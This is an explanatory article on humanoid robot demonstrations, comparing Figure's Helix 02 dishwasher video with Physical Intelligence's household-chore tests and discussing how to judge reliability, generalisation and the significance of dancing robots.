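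Figure wrote only that the robot makes these movements "when its hands are occupied", which may be the reason for them or may just describe what the hands were doing at the time. Figure did not explain how System 1 learned either movement. In its later release about tidying a bedroom, Figure wrote that Helix 02 had learned from new data, with no change to its core algorithm, how to open doors with its whole body and push furniture. Those are different movements, but they suggest how Figure usually teaches this kind of skill.

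Imitation is the likelier explanation for the kick as well. Networks of this kind mostly reproduce what they have seen in training, and Figure, which advertised a record on the same page, would probably have mentioned it if its robot had invented a new way to close a dishwasher. Leaving one of the robot's hands free would help test this. If it still used its foot, it would have learned the kick as a fixed step in the chore. If it used the free hand instead, the choice would at least depend on what its hands were doing, though it could have learned that from its training examples too.

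### The comparison with the Humanoid Olympics

Robots and Startups compared Figure with Physical Intelligence, another company teaching robots chores. It asked whether it was surprising that "the secretive Figure" had released its videos just as Physical Intelligence won Benjie Holson's "Humanoid Olympics". Physical Intelligence had published its results on 22 December, five weeks before Figure's release. Figure could have picked its publication date in response, but it could hardly have built and trained Helix 02 in that time, so the hint about timing is weak. Comparing the two companies is more useful than comparing Helix 02 with robots that do backflips, because both companies wanted robots to do housework.

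Holson's list in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* also began as a complaint about stunts. He was "kinda disappointed" by the World Humanoid Robot Games, where robots had kickboxed. As far as he could tell, all the fighters were the same small Unitree model running the same code.

Holson picked chores for his own contest that he expected to be too hard for robots trained the usual way, on teleoperated examples. He saw four weaknesses in this method. The operator can't feel the forces at the robot's wrists, has little control over the fingers beyond opening and closing them, has no sense of touch, and can place things only to within one to three centimetres. Folding a towel is possible despite these limits, but getting a key into a lock seemed much less feasible.

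The 15 chores formed five events, each with a bronze, a silver and a gold task. Entrants had to submit an uncut, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot doing the task by itself in no more than ten times Holson's own time. The table shows who had completed which tasks by the time he published a second round, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics: Part II*.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
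| Doors | Push door with a round knob: IHMC Robotics, in 18 seconds | Self-closing push door with a lever: unclaimed | Self-closing pull door with a lever: Physical Intelligence |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: Physical Intelligence | Turn a sock inside out: Physical Intelligence | Hang up a man's dress shirt: unclaimed |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels: Physical Intelligence | Make a peanut butter sandwich: Physical Intelligence | Use a key: Physical Intelligence, in an easier version |
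| Fingertips | Roll matched socks: Sunday Robotics | Use a dog-poop bag: Physical Intelligence | Peel an orange by hand: unclaimed |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a wet sponge: Physical Intelligence | Clean peanut butter off the gripper: Physical Intelligence | Wash a greasy pan: Physical Intelligence |

Physical Intelligence therefore completed ten tasks. Scientific American gave the total as 11, apparently counting the orange, which the robot peeled with a tool. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) says that the tool broke the rules and does not count this task as a success. The key task was also easier than Holson intended. He wanted the robot to receive a keyring dropped into its hand, then find and align the key without putting it down, but Physical Intelligence's robot picked the key up from a table. Holson still listed a one-handed version as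 open in the second round.

On average, the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a task. The company said it could have done more to raise these rates. It collected less than nine hours of data for most tasks, and about eight for the sock task.

Those few hours of examples were enough only because Physical Intelligence started from a version of its π0.6 model, which had already learned a lot about moving objects from many other robot tasks. When it gave the new data to an ordinary vision-language model without that training, the robot completed none of the tasks and averaged only 9% progress. Adcock also said in February that new chores would need matching data, but Figure did not publish the hours per task needed for a comparison.

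Physical Intelligence also did all this without elaborate hands, using "pure vision and pincer grippers", as Holson put it in a quote published by Robots and Startups. Cameras close to the fingers make up for some of the missing touch. Holson told Scientific American that a robot spreading peanut butter can judge how hard it is pushing by watching the knife press into the bread. This weakens the case for Figure's more complicated hands, though Figure 03's palm cameras could provide the same kind of information. Grippers may still not be enough for every chore. Physical Intelligence could not attempt the dress shirt because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve, and it judged the orange impossible without a tool.

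The two companies' results are hard to rank, because neither of Holson's lists includes a dishwasher. Figure chose one long chore that required a legged robot to keep its balance while carrying things. Physical Intelligence attempted many shorter chores, some with arms on a fixed base, and most did not test balance. But an outsider chose those chores and the company published its failure rate, which makes its results easier to interpret than a single successful run.

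Some of Holson's readers objected that the cleaning tasks rewarded a robot for waving a sponge around, whether or not anything got clean. He responded in the second round by adding a large ketchup spill that the robot must remove without leaving residue. He also added catching a thrown egg, hammering in a nail and putting on a duvet cover, and dropped the rule against sped-up video because robot companies wouldn't follow it. A Chinese company has since claimed to do better on some of the original tasks. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* credits it with peeling oranges, unlocking doors and turning socks up to 35% faster than Physical Intelligence, with 30% fewer examples. These numbers don't measure how often the robots fail.

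eWeek had covered Physical Intelligence's results in December with more scepticism than it later showed towards Figure. Harvey (2025), in *The Robot Olympics Are Here*, warned that success could depend on the lighting, the position of an object or a slightly too wet sponge. He wanted to see robots repeat their successes "across many trials, in many kitchens". eWeek's February article about Helix 02, by a different writer, did not ask Figure for either.

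## What reporters asked about messier homes

Two other writers did ask about other kitchens when Helix 02 came out. Tangermann ended his Futurism article by saying that the robot's performance in a different and "perhaps far messier" kitchen "remains to be seen", and he advised readers to be wary of carefully staged demonstrations. The Decoder also asked about other kitchen layouts, and noted that the dishes were plastic and that Figure had not given an error rate or the number of attempts.

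Somebody thinking of buying a home robot would want to know how often it finishes the chore in a familiar kitchen (reliability), how many failed runs the company left out of the film (selection), whether it works in a house where it has never been (generalisation), and whether it is safe near adults, children and pets. A good answer to one of these questions is little evidence of a good answer to the others. A robot might finish 99 runs in 100 in Figure's kitchen and fail in the house next door, or put the dishes away correctly in every house and still fall on a child.

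The Decoder's remarks cover reliability, selection and generalisation, while Tangermann's cover only generalisation. Neither article mentioned safety. An unfamiliar kitchen poses a different problem from a messier one. The robot has to work out which cupboard the plates belong in, whereas in a messy kitchen it may know the cupboard but find a cereal box in front of it.

These doubts predated the video. When Figure launched its third robot in October 2025, it said the robot could manage stairs, tight corners and changing layouts. The Decoder objected in *Figure AI claims its Figure 03 robot can wash dishes, clean floors* that the robot's handling of toys, pets and cramped kitchens was "still unproven", and that every demonstration had come from Figure. Figure's January release does not mention pets or a second kitchen.

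### What one good run can show

If one failure ruins the run and the actions don't affect one another, a robot that gets 99% of its actions right finishes all 61 only about 54% of the time. A robot that gets 99.9% right finishes about 94% of the time. A viewer could not see the difference between the two robots in any single action.

The result depends heavily on how often the robot recovers from mistakes, which Figure doesn't report. The table assumes that the robot can retry a failed action once, with the same chance of success as on the first try.

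| Success per action | Runs finished with no recovery | If the robot can retry half of its failures | If it can retry all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% | 3% | 54% |
| 95% | 4% | 20% | 86% |
| 99% | 54% | 73% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 94% | 97% | Over 99.9% |

A robot that fumbles one action in twenty but can always try again is therefore more reliable than one that fumbles one in a hundred and never can. However, some failures are final. A robot can pick up a plastic cup it has dropped, but not a glass that has shattered. Plastic dishes make each grasp easier and also let the robot recover when it drops one, which moves it towards the right-hand column.

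A real robot's actions do affect one another. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that trials of a robot may be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or a continuous period of operation. Actions within a run may also be correlated, since a badly calibrated camera can spoil many grasps in a row. Failures then cluster in a few runs, and the robot finishes more of the others than the simple formula predicts. The percentages above are illustrations, not estimates of how Helix 02 performs.

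A company can also choose to publish its best run. A robot that finishes one run in five has about an 89% chance of at least one clean run in ten tries. Ten four-minute tries take 40 minutes, plus the time to put the dishes back. A robot that finishes only one run in twenty has a 90% chance of a clean run within 45 tries, or three hours of running time. A company with an unreliable robot could therefore have made the same film in an afternoon, though we don't know that Figure selected its run this way.

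A single film can prove that the robot is capable of the whole chore, but not whether it nearly always succeeds or rarely does. *Physical AI* calculates that when a robot succeeds in 20 out of 20 independent trials, the usual 95% confidence interval for its true success rate starts at 83.2%. If the published run was the only one, the same formula gives a lower limit of 2.5%. Counting the 61 actions as 61 successful trials doesn't help. That gives a lower limit of about 94% per action, but a robot with that rate and no way to recover from a failed action would finish 2.5% of its runs.

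Billy Perrigo, who visited Figure for TIME (2025) the previous August, saw its robots perform worse than in a recent company video. A week before his visit, Figure had posted a video of a Figure 02 folding five towels in a row. Perrigo watched two robots of the same model fold towels and try to drop them in a basket. More often than not, the towel caught on the edge, the robot froze, and an engineer had to restart it. A robot that fails more than half the time would succeed five times in a row less than once in 32 tries. The setups may have differed, and he describes only one session, so this doesn't prove that Figure picked a lucky take. In another demonstration, a robot twice dropped laundry and could not pick it up, then loaded the washer on the third try, so a video of that try alone would have left out the failures.

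Hans Peter Brondmo, a former vice president at Google's Everyday Robot project, told TIME that people in robotics learn "to never trust a YouTube video". Figure's unedited hour of a robot sorting packages, released in June 2025, deserves more trust than a four-minute video. An hour contains many repetitions, so a lucky take is much harder to select, and viewers can count the mistakes.

### Figure's replies

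Figure stated in its release that all the videos were "fully autonomous, not teleoperated". This mattered because some rivals relied on operators. Fortune (2026) reported that when a Wall Street Journal reporter tried out Neo, the home robot from 1X, it did none of its tasks autonomously. But Figure's statement doesn't answer any of the four questions, and a fully autonomous robot can still fail most of the time.

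Adcock went further on 13 February, in a live interview on TBPN's *Anthropic Hits $380B Valuation, Become Unsloppable, WSJ Mansion Section* (2026). He repeated that Figure had never published a teleoperated video and accused many competitors of publishing them without making the teleoperation clear. One of the hosts gave the example of a robot that broke a plate one time in 100, and asked how consistent a robot would have to be before Figure could sell it. At that rate, a household that runs its dishwasher daily would lose three or four plates a year. Adcock said the standard would have to be "something pretty high", especially for safety, but gave no number and did not say how close Helix 02 was to meeting it.

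His general standard was a robot that works autonomously for many minutes, then for hours and days. At the pace of the dishwasher video, a robot would perform about 7,300 actions in an eight-hour day. To complete nine out of ten such days without an unrecovered failure, it could average only about one such failure per 70,000 actions.

Adcock acknowledged that the robot was not ready for homes. He told TBPN that one of Figure's top goals for 2026 was to put a robot into a home it had never seen and have it do general housework from start to finish. He therefore did not dispute the doubt that Tangermann and The Decoder had raised about unfamiliar kitchens, but treated it as work still to do. Figure pursued the goal later that year with trials of Helix 2.5 in 30 homes.

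Safety came up only in passing. A host remarked that factories are easier than homes because a robot there won't fall on a dog or a child, then asked when a humanoid would be able to bench-press a heavy barbell. Adcock answered the barbell question. Elsewhere in the interview, he listed privacy and safety among the hard problems Figure was working on in parallel.

Adcock had told TIME in the autumn that making a robot extremely safe in the home was "maybe one of the hardest problems we face", and that the Figure 03 he was testing in his own house, where he has young children, was under "hardcore babysitting". He also said that Figure had its own version of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people, but he would not reveal what it contained. The most concrete evidence came when Perrigo tried to push a robot over, and it stayed up even when he threw most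 of his weight against it. That matters because a falling robot can injure somebody. Adcock also said that people will be able to overpower and outrun the robots. That may be true of adults, but it would not protect a baby on the floor if a machine weighing about 60 kilograms tripped.

### Data as the answer

Adcock saw training data as the obstacle to having the robot do more chores, so Figure planned to spend at least $100 million on it in 2026. He told TBPN that the company was "extremely data constrained" and that random recordings would not work, because the data had to match what the model observes and the movements it can command.

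TIME had reported that Figure gathered some of this material by having about a dozen people in headsets walk around a mock kitchen at its headquarters, filming their own hands as they moved bottles and other objects. Figure was also filling a loft with different kitchen and factory layouts, which suggests it did not expect one kitchen to be enough. Adcock said the robots had learned to fold towels from only 80 hours of video. If Perrigo watched those same robots, 80 hours was enough to teach them to fold towels but not to put them in the basket reliably.

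Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum, doubted that this approach would work. In a blog post quoted by TIME, he argued that visual data alone can't teach a machine to be dexterous because it leaves out touch. Figure 03's fingertips can sense touch, but a video of someone picking up a glass doesn't record how hard the person squeezed, so Figure would need another source for that part of the skill.

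The article also noted that a company with high costs and no disclosed revenue benefits from arguing that data is the only thing missing. TIME's owner, Marc Benioff, runs Salesforce, which has invested in Figure, so the magazine had no obvious motive to be hard on the company. Physical Intelligence had already tested whether a robot trained in more homes does better in a home it has never seen, as it should if Adcock is right that data is what holds robots back.

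### The π0.5 tests of April 2025

Nine months before the dishwasher video, Physical Intelligence put robots running its π0.5 model into three real homes that were absent from the training data. The robots had two arms with pincer grippers and rolled on wheels, so they didn't have to balance as Figure's robot does. The company had collected about 400 hours of data from such robots doing chores in roughly 100 homes. It combined this with data from other sources, including stationary robot arms, captioned web images, and people coaching a robot through a chore in words. These other sources supplied 97.6% of the examples in the first stage of training.

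In each home, the researchers gave the robot a general command, such as putting the dishes in the sink, and the model worked out the steps itself. Most of these chores took two to five minutes, about as long as Figure's. The researchers ran ten trials per task and published their scoring rules. In the dishes task, the robot earned one point for picking up each of four items near a sink and another for putting it in. In the drawer task, it earned one point each for picking up the object, opening the drawer, putting the object inside and closing the drawer. Readers can therefore tell what a partial score means, whereas Figure never explained what counts as one of its 61 actions.

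Physical Intelligence reports that the robots consistently succeeded at a variety of tasks in all three homes. It ran more detailed comparisons in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were also absent from the training data, and found that scores there were representative of those in the real homes.

The experiment most relevant to Adcock's claim varied the number of places in the training data from 3 to 104. Average performance generally rose with the number of places. With 104, the model did about as well on these chores as a control model trained on the test rooms themselves, so being in an unfamiliar room was almost no disadvantage. Because each version saw the same number of different examples, the improvement came from the variety of places rather than the amount of data. But a model trained on the 104 places without the data from other robots and the web did significantly worse. These results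 support Adcock's view that data is a large part of the answer, but they also suggest that $100 million spent on one kitchen would teach a robot little about other kitchens.

In another test, the robot had to pick a named object out of five and put it in a drawer or a sink. Physical Intelligence reports a success rate of 83% for familiar types of object and 94% for types missing from the training data, such as a funnel and a grill lighter. The rate was probably higher for unfamiliar objects because they only had to go into a drawer, while the figure for familiar ones averages the drawer and the sink. When the researchers left out the web data, success with unfamiliar types fell to 74%.

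These tests have weaknesses too, such as running only ten trials per task. According to *RoboLab* (2026), which presents a simulated test for robot policies, ten pass-or-fail trials leave a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%, and 19 points when it is near 90%. Giving partial credit helps because each trial then yields more information. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, cites a comparison that needed 80 pass-or-fail trials but only 18 with a continuous score.

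According to the same review, a company's claim that its robot can handle unseen objects should be judged by the number of objects tested, not the number of attempts. By the same reasoning, we can learn a good deal about three homes from thirty trials in them, but much less about other people's homes. If we score each home as a pass or a fail and the robot passes in all three, the lower limit for the share of similar homes where it would pass is only 29%.

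Physical Intelligence also did the testing itself and left cancelled episodes out of the results, including some in which the robot broke down. But it published videos of failures alongside successes and described what went wrong. The robots failed with unfamiliar drawer handles, an arm sometimes blocked the robot's view of the spill it was supposed to wipe, and a recurrent error was opening and closing a drawer several times while putting things away. Physical Intelligence presented the work at the Conference on Robot Learning in September 2025, so this way of testing was public well before Figure's release.

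This shows that Figure could have run such a test. Ten attempts in each of three borrowed kitchens would have taken two hours of running time, plus the work of moving the robot and resetting the dishes. It doesn't show that Helix 02 would have passed, because putting four dishes in a sink is easier than unloading a dishwasher into cupboards, and a robot on wheels can't trip the way a walking one can.

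Figure gave neither a success rate nor a number of trials, and *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends reporting both. The paper compares two policies on a pancake task, one with 15 successes in 18 trials (83%) and the other with 11 in 17 (65%). Even with that gap, there is an 11% chance that the second policy is better. With more trials and the same percentages, that chance would shrink.

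### A checklist for robot videos

In June 2026, Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* gave viewers advice that addressed several of these doubts. Dipam Patel, a doctoral candidate in computer science at Purdue University, suggested checking whether the company explicitly says the robot is autonomous, whether the robot is in a new place or the one where it trained, and whether the video plays at normal speed.

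Figure's dishwasher video does well on Patel's check for autonomy, because the company explicitly says the robot acted autonomously. It probably does well on speed too, because Figure describes a four-minute task and the video lasts four minutes. It does badly on location, because Helix 02 had very probably trained in that kitchen. Patel's checks don't cover how many attempts the film took or what would happen if a child walked in.

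Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told Ars Technica that the real measure of a robot is "quantitative, large-scale evaluations" in real-world environments. He said a robot that can pour a glass of wine may not be able to pour from any bottle into any glass in any room, which is much harder than doing a backflip in one stage demo. This standard favors his company, which had published tests of this kind when Figure had not. It is also the right standard for a product meant for other people's houses, although Physical Intelligence's own tests covered three homes, which is hardly large-scale.

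Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics told Ars Technica that when a robot looks like a person, people assume it can do everything a person with the same skill could do. Hurst was talking about dancing, but the mistake is at least as easy to make with chores. A person who can empty one dishwasher can empty nearly any other, so people naturally expect the same of a robot with two arms and two legs.

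## Adcock's remark that dancing is trivial

A dance can mislead viewers as easily as a chore can. Adcock reportedly made this point bluntly, saying that dancing robots are trivial and that intelligent control is the hard part. No dated post or recording of the remark has surfaced, so the wording may be someone's paraphrase, and the word "trivial" in particular is too uncertain to support much interpretation.

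Adcock's documented statements from February 2026 come close to calling dancing trivial. Peter Diamandis interviewed him at Figure's headquarters for the podcast Moonshots. Lobstercast's *The Humanoid Takeover* (2026), a machine-generated summary, quotes him on Chinese robots: "We've not seen any closed-loop AI control from these systems at all." He added that they were "basically doing open loop, hand-controlled operations". According to another summary, Ray Data Co's *Moonshots EP 229* (2026), he said that most of Figure's competitors either operate their robots remotely or replay stored motions. Neither summary contains the word "trivial", but either could easily have omitted one sentence from an interview that lasts an hour and 43 minutes.

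The second half of the remark is better supported. It Can Think's *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?* reports that Adcock argued at GTC, Nvidia's developer conference, that the main challenge was general-purpose intelligence rather than manufacturing. By February he had narrowed the challenge to training data. That is a bolder claim than saying control is hard, because it implies that Figure has already solved control.

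### Chinese computers and hands

According to TBPN Digest, Adcock said on TBPN on 13 February that Figure was at least a few years ahead of Chinese makers. His reasons were that Unitree's robots run small learned controllers on onboard computers too weak for Helix, and that Chinese robots lack the five-fingered hands he considers necessary for human-like dexterity.

The claim about computers is plausible for Unitree's cheaper robots. The first Helix had 7 billion parameters in System 2 alone, which take up 14 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each. Unitree offers developers a version of its G1 with an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a compact computer for running neural networks, typically with 16 gigabytes. A model of that size would barely fit, since the robot also needs memory for camera images, and it might run too slowly. But a maker can install a bigger computer far more quickly than it can develop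 a new robot, so this is weak evidence of a years-long lead.

The claim about hands is wrong as a general statement, because Unitree sells a five-fingered hand, the Dex5. Such hands also matter less than Adcock suggested, since Physical Intelligence completed ten of Holson's fifteen household challenges with pincer grippers.

Adcock's broadest claim, as Ray Data Co summarized it, was that nobody else had run a humanoid on neural networks for more than a minute without a break. The obvious possible counterexample is the long, continuous film of Atlas walking and handling objects that Boston Dynamics and Toyota Research Institute published in August 2025. The claim would certainly be false if it covered all robots, because Physical Intelligence's wheeled robots had done chores lasting two to five minutes in strangers' homes in spring 2025.

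In May, a reporter for Understanding AI (2026) visited China and watched a robot from the Chinese company Galbot take boxes off a shelf in a pharmaceutical warehouse and drop them into a chute. It needed about 40 seconds per box, though Galbot said newer installations were twice as fast. The company also had to train it on each new product, which it said took five minutes. This is slow, narrow work, but picking varied boxes off shelves requires closed-loop control, because the robot has to use vision to guide its movements. Adcock's "any" was probably too strong in February and clearly too strong by May.

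Adcock had also been quick to dismiss earlier Chinese robot footage. In November 2025 the Shenzhen company UBTECH released a video of hundreds of its Walker S2 humanoids standing in formation and marching. Ngo (2025), in *‘It is fake’*, quotes Adcock's response that only the robot in front was real. Adcock cited the reflections of ceiling lights on the robots' heads as evidence. Even if he was right about the reflections, they could show only that the video was fake, not how UBTECH controls a real robot.

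### How a robot learns a dance

A humanoid's dance usually starts with a person dancing in a motion-capture studio or in front of an ordinary camera, in which case a program estimates the dancer's joint positions from the footage. Both methods produce a list of poses, dozens for each second, which engineers then retarget to the robot's body. This takes some judgement, because a robot with short arms can't copy both the angle of the dancer's elbow and the spot where the hand touches the hip. A careless conversion also leaves the feet sliding over the floor or sunk into it.

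Sending the converted poses straight to the motors would not work, because they contain positions but no forces. A robot with a heavier torso than the dancer's needs a different push from the leg to put its knee in the same place. Engineers therefore have a neural network control a simulated robot and reward it for staying close to the recording.

Xue Bin Peng, Pieter Abbeel, Sergey Levine and Michiel van de Panne set the pattern in *DeepMimic* (2018), which taught animated characters and a simulated Atlas to do flips, cartwheels and spin kicks. (Levine later co-founded Physical Intelligence, so one of the people behind the standard way to teach robots stunts now runs a company that teaches them chores.) At every step the simulated body earns a reward for imitation:

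r = 0.65 × exp(−2P) + 0.10 × exp(−0.1V) + 0.15 × exp(−40E) + 0.10 × exp(−10C)

Each capital letter stands for a sum of squared errors. P covers the joint angles in radians, V the joints' turning speeds, E the positions of the hands and feet in metres, and C the position of the centre of mass. A perfect match makes every error zero and every exponential 1, so the reward is 1.

Suppose the robot's knee is 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) off and turning 1 radian per second too slowly, one hand is 10 centimetres out of place, the centre of mass is 5 centimetres off, and everything else is right.

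| Term | Squared error | Exponential | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angles | 0.3² = 0.09 | exp(−0.18) = 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Joint speeds | 1² = 1 | exp(−0.1) = 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Hands and feet | 0.1² = 0.01 | exp(−0.4) = 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Centre of mass | 0.05² = 0.0025 | exp(−0.025) = 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The total is 0.83. If the hand drifts to 20 centimetres from its target, the third exponential drops to 0.20 and the total to 0.76. At half a metre, that exponential is nearly zero, and moving the hand a little closer barely raises the total.

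Because the reward is so flat far from the target, a backflip is hard to learn. An untrained network that starts each attempt on the ground never gets the body upside down in the air, so it never receives the reward for that part of the motion. *DeepMimic* deals with this by starting many attempts partway through the recording, including in mid-air, and by ending an attempt as soon as the body falls. Training maximises the reward over the whole attempt, so the network learns to put an arm slightly out of position if that prevents a later fall.

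Engineers use domain randomisation to get the result onto a real robot, as Figure did for System 0. One simulated copy dances on a slippery floor, another has an extra kilogram in its chest, and a third has motors that respond a few milliseconds late.

Two 2025 projects show how far motion tracking has come. *BeyondMimic*, by Liao and colleagues, trained a real Unitree G1 to do cartwheels, sprints and spinning jumps, using the same training settings for all of them. It then combined the skills into a single model that users can steer towards a waypoint or around an obstacle without retraining it. Nvidia's *SONIC* enlarged its motion-tracking network from 1.2 million to 42 million parameters and trained it on 700 hours of recorded human movement. Figure's System 0 is similar in scale. *SONIC* also connected its tracker to a vision-language-action model, much as Figure put System 0 underneath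 System 1.

### What a dancing robot corrects

The harshest reading of "trivial" is that a dancing robot merely plays back a recording. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, made a similar claim at Davos on 22 January 2026, five days before Figure's release. According to Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026), an account of the session, he said of kung fu and backflip demonstrations, "This is all precomputed." He described motions planned in advance from handwritten models of the robot's physics, with a bit of reinforcement learning on top, according to the same account.

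Pure playback would fail because small errors in balance grow quickly. A robot turning on the ball of one foot can be modelled as a rod balanced on its end, with its centre of mass 80 centimetres up. If nothing corrects a lean of one degree, it grows to about 17 degrees within a second, and the robot falls shortly afterwards. Real floors, joints and batteries constantly produce errors of this size. A robot that finishes a two-minute routine must therefore have corrected itself throughout, so "open loop" is the wrong term for how it controls its body.

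LeCun's description of the method also seems out of date. Kuindersma, who worked on Atlas for many years, told Quanta Magazine that his field no longer treats a leg as an inverted pendulum, the kind of model such planning depended on.

Adcock and LeCun's case is stronger when it comes to the robot's surroundings. A typical tracking policy takes in joint angles, joint speeds, the tilt and motion of the torso, and the next poses in the recording, but no camera images. If a stagehand leaves a chair in the way, the robot will kick it and then try to recover. Some systems, such as *BeyondMimic*, can steer around obstacles, but a stage routine doesn't require that.

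System 0 has no camera either, and it learned by the same method, motion tracking, so if that is trivial, the bottom layer of Helix 02 is too. Adcock's distinction holds only for where the poses come from. A dancing robot follows poses recorded before the show, while System 0 follows targets that System 1 has just worked out.

### Why dances became cheap

"Trivial" could also mean that almost any competent team can now produce a dance, which is mostly true. The method is public, the same settings work for many different motions, and laboratories can buy the robot. Results have also improved quickly. Understanding AI reports that a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, while the fastest robot a year earlier took more than 20 seconds. Figure published its own stunt that September.

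Much of the saving comes from practising in simulation. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, told The Robot Report that simulation doesn't seem to work for dexterity, so companies pay people to operate robots like puppets, which yields only eight hours of data for eight hours of work. He doubted that this method would ever produce 100,000 years of data. A thousand operators working eight hours every day would need 300 years to collect that much, while Figure's 200,000 simulated robots would need six months at real-world speed.

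Simulated practice was of little use until somebody built motors that could survive mistakes on a real robot. Sangbae Kim of MIT, who pioneered such motors in his four-legged Cheetah robots, told Quanta Magazine that people had tried reinforcement learning long before, but that with conventional motors "the robot just breaks" whenever it makes a mistake. His motors give a little on impact. They also turn electric current into a proportional force with little error, so the controller can use the current to estimate how hard a joint is pushing. These motors have become cheaper over the past decade. Making a robot dance is now relatively easy because other people have already done the hardest development work.

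A dance routine is also short, which suits the hardware. Understanding AI cites Reyk Knuhtsen of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who said that a year or two ago Unitree's G1 overheated after at most five minutes of carrying a couple of kilograms and then had to rest for half an hour or longer. Unitree has improved the robot, which now works for five to 15 minutes and then rests for ten. A robot with those limits can dance at a gala but can't work an eight-hour shift. It is unclear whether other makers' robots overheat as much, since researchers know Unitree's best.

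### Dances as evidence about chores

Most people who belittle dancing robots are making a milder claim than either of these: that dancing is little evidence that a robot can do useful work. Brian Machado, chief executive of the robot company Bracket Bot, summed up the argument Pathak had made in San Francisco when he told Understanding AI that "the floor doesn't do anything." A pillow, a bag of chips and a glass of water, by contrast, each respond differently to the same squeeze.

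Robot manipulation has disappointed researchers for much longer than robot dancing has. Rodney Brooks traces the work back to 1961, when Heinrich Ernst, a doctoral student of Claude Shannon's at MIT, connected a mechanical arm and hand to a computer and had it pick up and stack blocks. Robots have improved enormously since then, but even Physical Intelligence's robots took four to ten times as long as a person on nearly all of Holson's chores. Understanding AI reports that the company needed 176 successful demonstrations to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out.

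Still, a dance shows that a robot's motors are strong and quick enough, that its joints survive repeated impacts, and that a learned controller can keep its body upright while its arms swing. A legged robot needs all of this for chores such as carrying bowls across a kitchen.

In 2025, researchers from Stanford and Simon Fraser University built TWIST, a system that makes a humanoid robot copy the whole-body posture of a live operator. The robot follows poses as a dancing robot does, but the poses come from a person who can see what needs doing. Motion tracking can therefore do useful work when a human supplies the intelligence, which is roughly what Adcock's remark implies. The robot's motors also tended to overheat after five to ten minutes, especially when it crouched, as it would often need to when emptying the bottom rack of a dishwasher.

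### Stairs, doors and force

The remark is weakest if it implies that controlling a robot's body is a solved problem. Hurst and Kuindersma would not tell Quanta Magazine that their robots could handle any stairs or doorway. Nikita Rudin, chief executive of Flexion Robotics, also argues in TWIML AI's *Intelligent Robots in 2026* (2026) that locomotion is far from solved. One reason he gives is that camera images add noise to the training and make it much harder to move a policy from simulation to a real robot. Staying upright is easy on predictable ground such as a flat stage, where a robot can dance without cameras, but on an unfamiliar staircase it has to locate the next step before it puts its foot down.

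Doors also require a robot to control force, a difficulty that several of the magazine's interviewees considered basic. Most learned policies control the positions of a robot's parts but not the forces they exert. If a robot writing on a whiteboard controls only the marker's position and misjudges the board by a few millimetres, it either misses the board or crushes the tip. For more than 40 years engineers have known how to avoid this by programming the arm to behave as if a spring were attached to it, soft in the direction of the board and stiff along its surface. But they have to know the robot, the task and the surroundings in advance, so the solution doesn't carry over to a house full of unknown objects.

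Kuindersma said there was "no world" in which useful autonomous humanoids control only their positions. Carolina Parada, who heads robotics at Google DeepMind, was surprised at how much policies without any other sensing could do. But she thought an internet-sized collection of position data would very likely not be enough, because people feel resistance when they open a bottle.

Adcock claims that only data is missing. Lobstercast quotes him as telling Diamandis, "If you can tele-operate it, you can learn it." Russ Tedrake of MIT made a similar argument to Quanta Magazine, blaming the software because today's hardware is "incredibly capable" when a human brain controls it remotely. The argument works fairly well for chores that an operator can do by sight, because a network with the same images might manage them too, but it is much weaker for the chores that Holson expected operators to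 struggle with. Kuindersma objects, much as Brooks did about touch, that videos and human demonstrations lack many of the signals a robot would need to learn intelligent force control.

Brooks is even more pessimistic. It Can Think cites him as arguing that today's humanoids won't be able to learn dexterous manipulation at all. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot*, reports that Brooks called the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking". He does expect plenty of humanoid robots in fifteen years, but he thinks they will look like neither today's machines nor people.

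### LeCun's wider doubt

LeCun agrees that dances are easy and intelligence is hard, but he applies the criticism to the whole industry, including Figure. The Mainstream's *Meta AI scientist warns the humanoid robot industry is entering a bubble* quotes him as saying at an MIT symposium, while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, that none of the new humanoid companies has any idea how to make its robots "smart enough to be generally useful". He repeated the claim more forcefully at Davos, this time saying "absolutely none of them".

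His example at Davos happened to be a dishwasher. He said a ten-year-old who has never done the job can clear the table and fill the machine at the first attempt because she has a *world model*, an internal sense of what her actions will cause. Current robots have to see the job done many times. Figure's video five days later was not meant as a reply, and it could not have refuted him, because Helix 02 had very probably trained in that kitchen. A first attempt in an unfamiliar kitchen would be a fairer test.

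LeCun wants to train networks on huge amounts of video to predict what happens next in outline rather than pixel by pixel. As evidence, he described showing one of these networks, V-JEPA 2, videos of impossible events, such as a ball stopping in mid-air. Its prediction error rose sharply, much as a ten-month-old baby stares at a floating object. This suggests that the network has learned some regularities of the physical world, but that is far short of being able to load a dishwasher. LeCun had left Meta and was starting a company based on this approach, so he stood to gain if investors lost faith in the existing ones.

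Neither summary of Adcock's interview with Diamandis mentions a reply to LeCun, but Adcock made a claim in it that supports the opposing view. He said that in the kitchen demonstration the network itself decided what to do next, such as pulling out the rack and taking the water cups rather than the coffee cups. If so, the robot was doing more than repeating movements. But a network can learn the order of a familiar chore from examples without any general understanding of kitchens, and viewers cannot tell from the video whether this one had that understanding or had only learned the order.

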